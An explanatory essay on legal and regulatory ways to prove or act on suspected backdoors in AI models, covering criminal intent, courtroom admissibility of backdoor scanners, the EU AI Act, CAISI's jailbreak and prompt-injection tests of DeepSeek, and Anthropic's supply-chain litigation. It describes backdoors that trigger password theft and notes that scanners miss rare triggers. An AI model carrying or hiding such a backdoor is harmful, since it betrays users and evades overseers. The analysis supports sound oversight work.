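People rarely put criminal intent in writing, so prosecutors usually infer it from circumstances. Most ordinary US criminal laws require the accused to have acted knowingly, meaning they were aware of the facts that made their conduct criminal. Deliberately avoiding those facts can count as knowing them. The standard is higher for people who help someone else commit a crime, because prosecutors must show that the helper wanted the crime to succeed.

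Just Security compares two prosecutions to show what this takes. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution adverts to remove explicit wording and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Three of its officers were convicted at trial, and two others pleaded guilty. FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. The guide concludes that three things mattered: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company had built its business around them.

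Under these tests, the people who sold WormGPT to criminals face much greater legal risk than the makers of GPT-J, the general-purpose model it was built on. A US Justice Department official made a similar point in an August 2025 speech about digital assets, telling developers that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime".

Prosecutors can sometimes rely on recklessness instead of intent, but they have struggled to do so against technology makers. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, and the jury acquitted. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" by Uber and charged the backup driver. In the guide's example of a successful case, a Californian's dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and many warnings. A developer who sold a model despite repeated,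 specific warnings that it contained a dangerous backdoor would resemble the dog owner more than Uber.

### Whether a jury would hear about a scan

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the opinion has to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The side offering the expert has to show that each condition is more likely met than not. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested judging a method's reliability by whether it can be tested, its error rate, the standards for using it, review by other scientists, and acceptance in the field.

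Scanners for hidden triggers do well on testability because researchers can plant a backdoor in a model and see whether the scanner finds it. But a claim that a suspect model has no backdoor is much harder to test, since a failed search may only mean that nobody tried the right phrase.

The error rate is a bigger problem. The tests of Microsoft's scanner on 13 clean models are consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to about 21%. A defence lawyer would also ask for the rate on models like the defendant's, and usually nobody would have measured it.

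There are no agreed standards for running a scan either. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different settings and a different final test for each of their two main backdoors, which is reasonable in research. In a criminal case, if an expert chose the settings after seeing how the suspect model had misbehaved, opposing lawyers could accuse the expert of adjusting the scanner until it flagged the model.

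Review by other scientists is more encouraging. Researchers publish their scanners, and rival groups try to break them or repeat parts of the work, sometimes with much worse results. The *Daubert* question is meant to encourage this kind of scrutiny, even though the results may undermine an expert's testimony.

Specialists broadly accept that scanners can find some planted backdoors in test models. They don't agree that an alarm shows a backdoor in a disputed commercial model, or that a clean result rules out one planted by a skilled maker. Some US states still decide admissibility mainly by whether specialists generally accept a method, and scan results would probably be hardest to get admitted there.

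On current evidence, a judge could reasonably exclude expert testimony that a model is probably backdoored because a scanner flagged it. A demonstration would be much easier to admit. For example, the scan might lead the expert to a phrase that makes the model steal passwords when added to ordinary requests, while similar phrases have no effect. If the expert showed this in court, the jury would hardly need to rely on the scanner. The same rules apply to a maker who offers a clean scan as proof of innocence.

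Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect investigators with black-box access to have the most difficulty getting their evidence admitted. Experts with full access may still have to explain techniques such as training-data attribution to people who have never heard of them.

### Forensic methods that courts accepted too early

Courts have admitted forensic methods for decades without good evidence that they worked. In 2009, a National Research Council review concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty. PCAST's 2016 review found that bite-mark comparison was far from scientifically valid and that there was still not enough evidence to validate matching bullets to guns. It found fingerprint comparison valid, but with a false-positive rate probably higher than many jurors would expect.

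Experts also overstated what their methods could show. In 2015 the FBI announced that at least 90% of the trial transcripts it had reviewed so far from microscopic hair comparison cases contained erroneous statements by its examiners.

*Conference on Proposed Amendments* (2019) records that these reviews led the people who draft the federal rules to ask whether Rule 702 should regulate forensic testimony specifically. The 2023 amendment was more general. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), many courts had been leaving Rule 702's requirements for the jury to weigh, when the judge should have decided first whether the evidence met them. The amendment wrote the judge's standard of proof into the rule.

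Once a few courts have admitted a forensic method, later courts can cite those decisions instead of asking for data, and the people who use the method have less reason to run tests that might show it is unreliable. Model scanning has hardly reached the courts, so its developers still have time to measure how often it raises false alarms before courts rely on it in cases where someone could be jailed.

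### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

Rule 702 applies when an expert uses a scanner and testifies about the result, but it does not clearly apply when a technician who only ran the scanner submits the printout. To close this gap, proposed Rule 707 would hold AI output offered without an expert to explain it to the Rule 702 standards, if the same opinion from a human would count as expert testimony.

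The rule would probably cover an AI agent's report that a model has a hidden loyalty. It probably wouldn't cover a log offered only to show what a financial assistant wrote, such as a recommendation of a fraudulent fund, though lawyers would still have to authenticate the log.

Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that public comment on the proposed rule ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and that in June 2026 the committee that oversees the federal rules sent it back for more study. The Advisory Committee had already written a narrower draft, which covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence and requires notice to the other side. It also ordinarily requires an expert, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commentators had argued that unbiased validation tests could establish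 an AI system's reliability without an expert.

According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider, among other things, whether the rule is needed at all. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put the earliest possible start more than three years away. For now, a party who wants to use a scan in federal court would be wise to bring an expert.

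### What European regulators can demand

Regulators in the European Union can start collecting evidence long before anyone has shown malice. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and policing. Providers must report a serious incident once they establish that their system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights.

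The provider must normally report the incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete, so a provider can't wait until it knows whether the cause was sabotage or a mistake.

The provider must also investigate. Before it informs the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could help with the problem in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's financial case, where the regulator learned too late that the provider had updated the model. But Article 73 only requires the provider to inform the authorities before making such a change, not to get their permission.

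Several other articles determine what evidence exists. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to the duties to record events automatically, keep the logs and maintain technical documentation. If a company using the system identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider and the authorities, and it takes on the reporting duty if it cannot reach the provider. Under Article 74, authorities can get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data where they need it for their work. They can also get the source code if they make a reasoned request and other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. The article does not name weights, so an authority's right to them could be disputed.

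These powers have gaps. The duties take effect in stages, so an investigator has to check whether they already apply. The financial firm in the worked case files a serious incident report, but it isn't clear that the Act would require one. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing but does not mention investment advice.

### Refusing a model without proof of malice

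Governments often reject technology because of what its maker could do. In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software, and it did not need to show that the company had ever planted malicious code. It cited the Russian government's power over Kaspersky and the software's deep access to customers' computers.

The US government has also done some testing of Chinese AI models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, to evaluate foreign models for security problems, including backdoors. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94%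 of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

These results are a good reason to keep DeepSeek's model away from sensitive systems. They are very weak evidence of malicious design, because a company that had spent little on safety training would probably get similar results. None of the published figures concerned a hidden trigger.

The hardest recent case involves an American company, Anthropic, whose terms barred the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 the department declared Claude a supply chain risk under two laws. An internal memo described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and raised the possibility that it had a backdoor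 or a concealed bias, but did not report finding either.

Two courts then reached opposite results. In August, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found one designation unlawful. The law defines the risk as one that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or maliciously introduce an unwanted function. Officials first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it. The government then relied on the risk of a poisoned update, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left distrust of Anthropic as its only reason for singling out the company. Judge Rita Lin found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage and ruled that the government had unlawfully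 retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement law. The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems, whether the department or its contractors did so, would pose a national security risk covered by the law.

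Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning when Congress's words point to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three earlier cases.

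### Whether capability is enough

The best argument for acting on capability is that proof of malice may never be available. A model's maker is better placed than anyone to hide a backdoor, and scanners have failed against people who knew how the scanners worked. A military that waited for proof could therefore end up acting only against careless saboteurs. The potential harms are also lopsided. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, MeriTalk reported, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", Anthropic, against the military's need to secure AI during an active conflict.

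Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty, and that the California decision gave this too little weight. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal. The concern is fair, but it is about a contract term that Anthropic stated openly, which is of little use in judging how likely a secret backdoor is. A department that finds the term unacceptable can buy from another vendor.

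The main objection to relying on a vendor's capability for sabotage is that nearly every vendor has it. If any maker could poison an update, knowing that Anthropic could do so barely helps distinguish a loyal supplier from a saboteur (the likelihood ratio is about 1). Applied consistently, the argument would also exclude the companies that replaced Anthropic. Officials therefore need another reason to single out one vendor. If distrust without evidence is enough, they can punish a critic or protect a favoured competitor and claim to be acting on security grounds.

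The California court noted that the department and its contractors test each new Claude model before using it, and that nothing in the government's record explained why this testing would miss hidden biases. One possible explanation, from research on backdoors, is that ordinary tests can easily miss a rare trigger. But the same concern applies to every model whose training the buyer did not control, so it doesn't justify singling out Claude.

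Capability therefore seems a good enough reason for a buyer to choose another product, but a poor reason for a government to label a particular company a threat. The California order left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully, but blocked much broader measures. These included a ban on military contractors doing any business with the company, which the government conceded had no statutory basis.

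A buyer can also limit what a vendor can do without accusing anyone. Deployed Claude models do not change on their own, and an update means installing a new model. A department worried about poisoned updates could keep the version it had tested until it had examined the next one, whoever the vendor was. That would not remove a backdoor already in the tested version.
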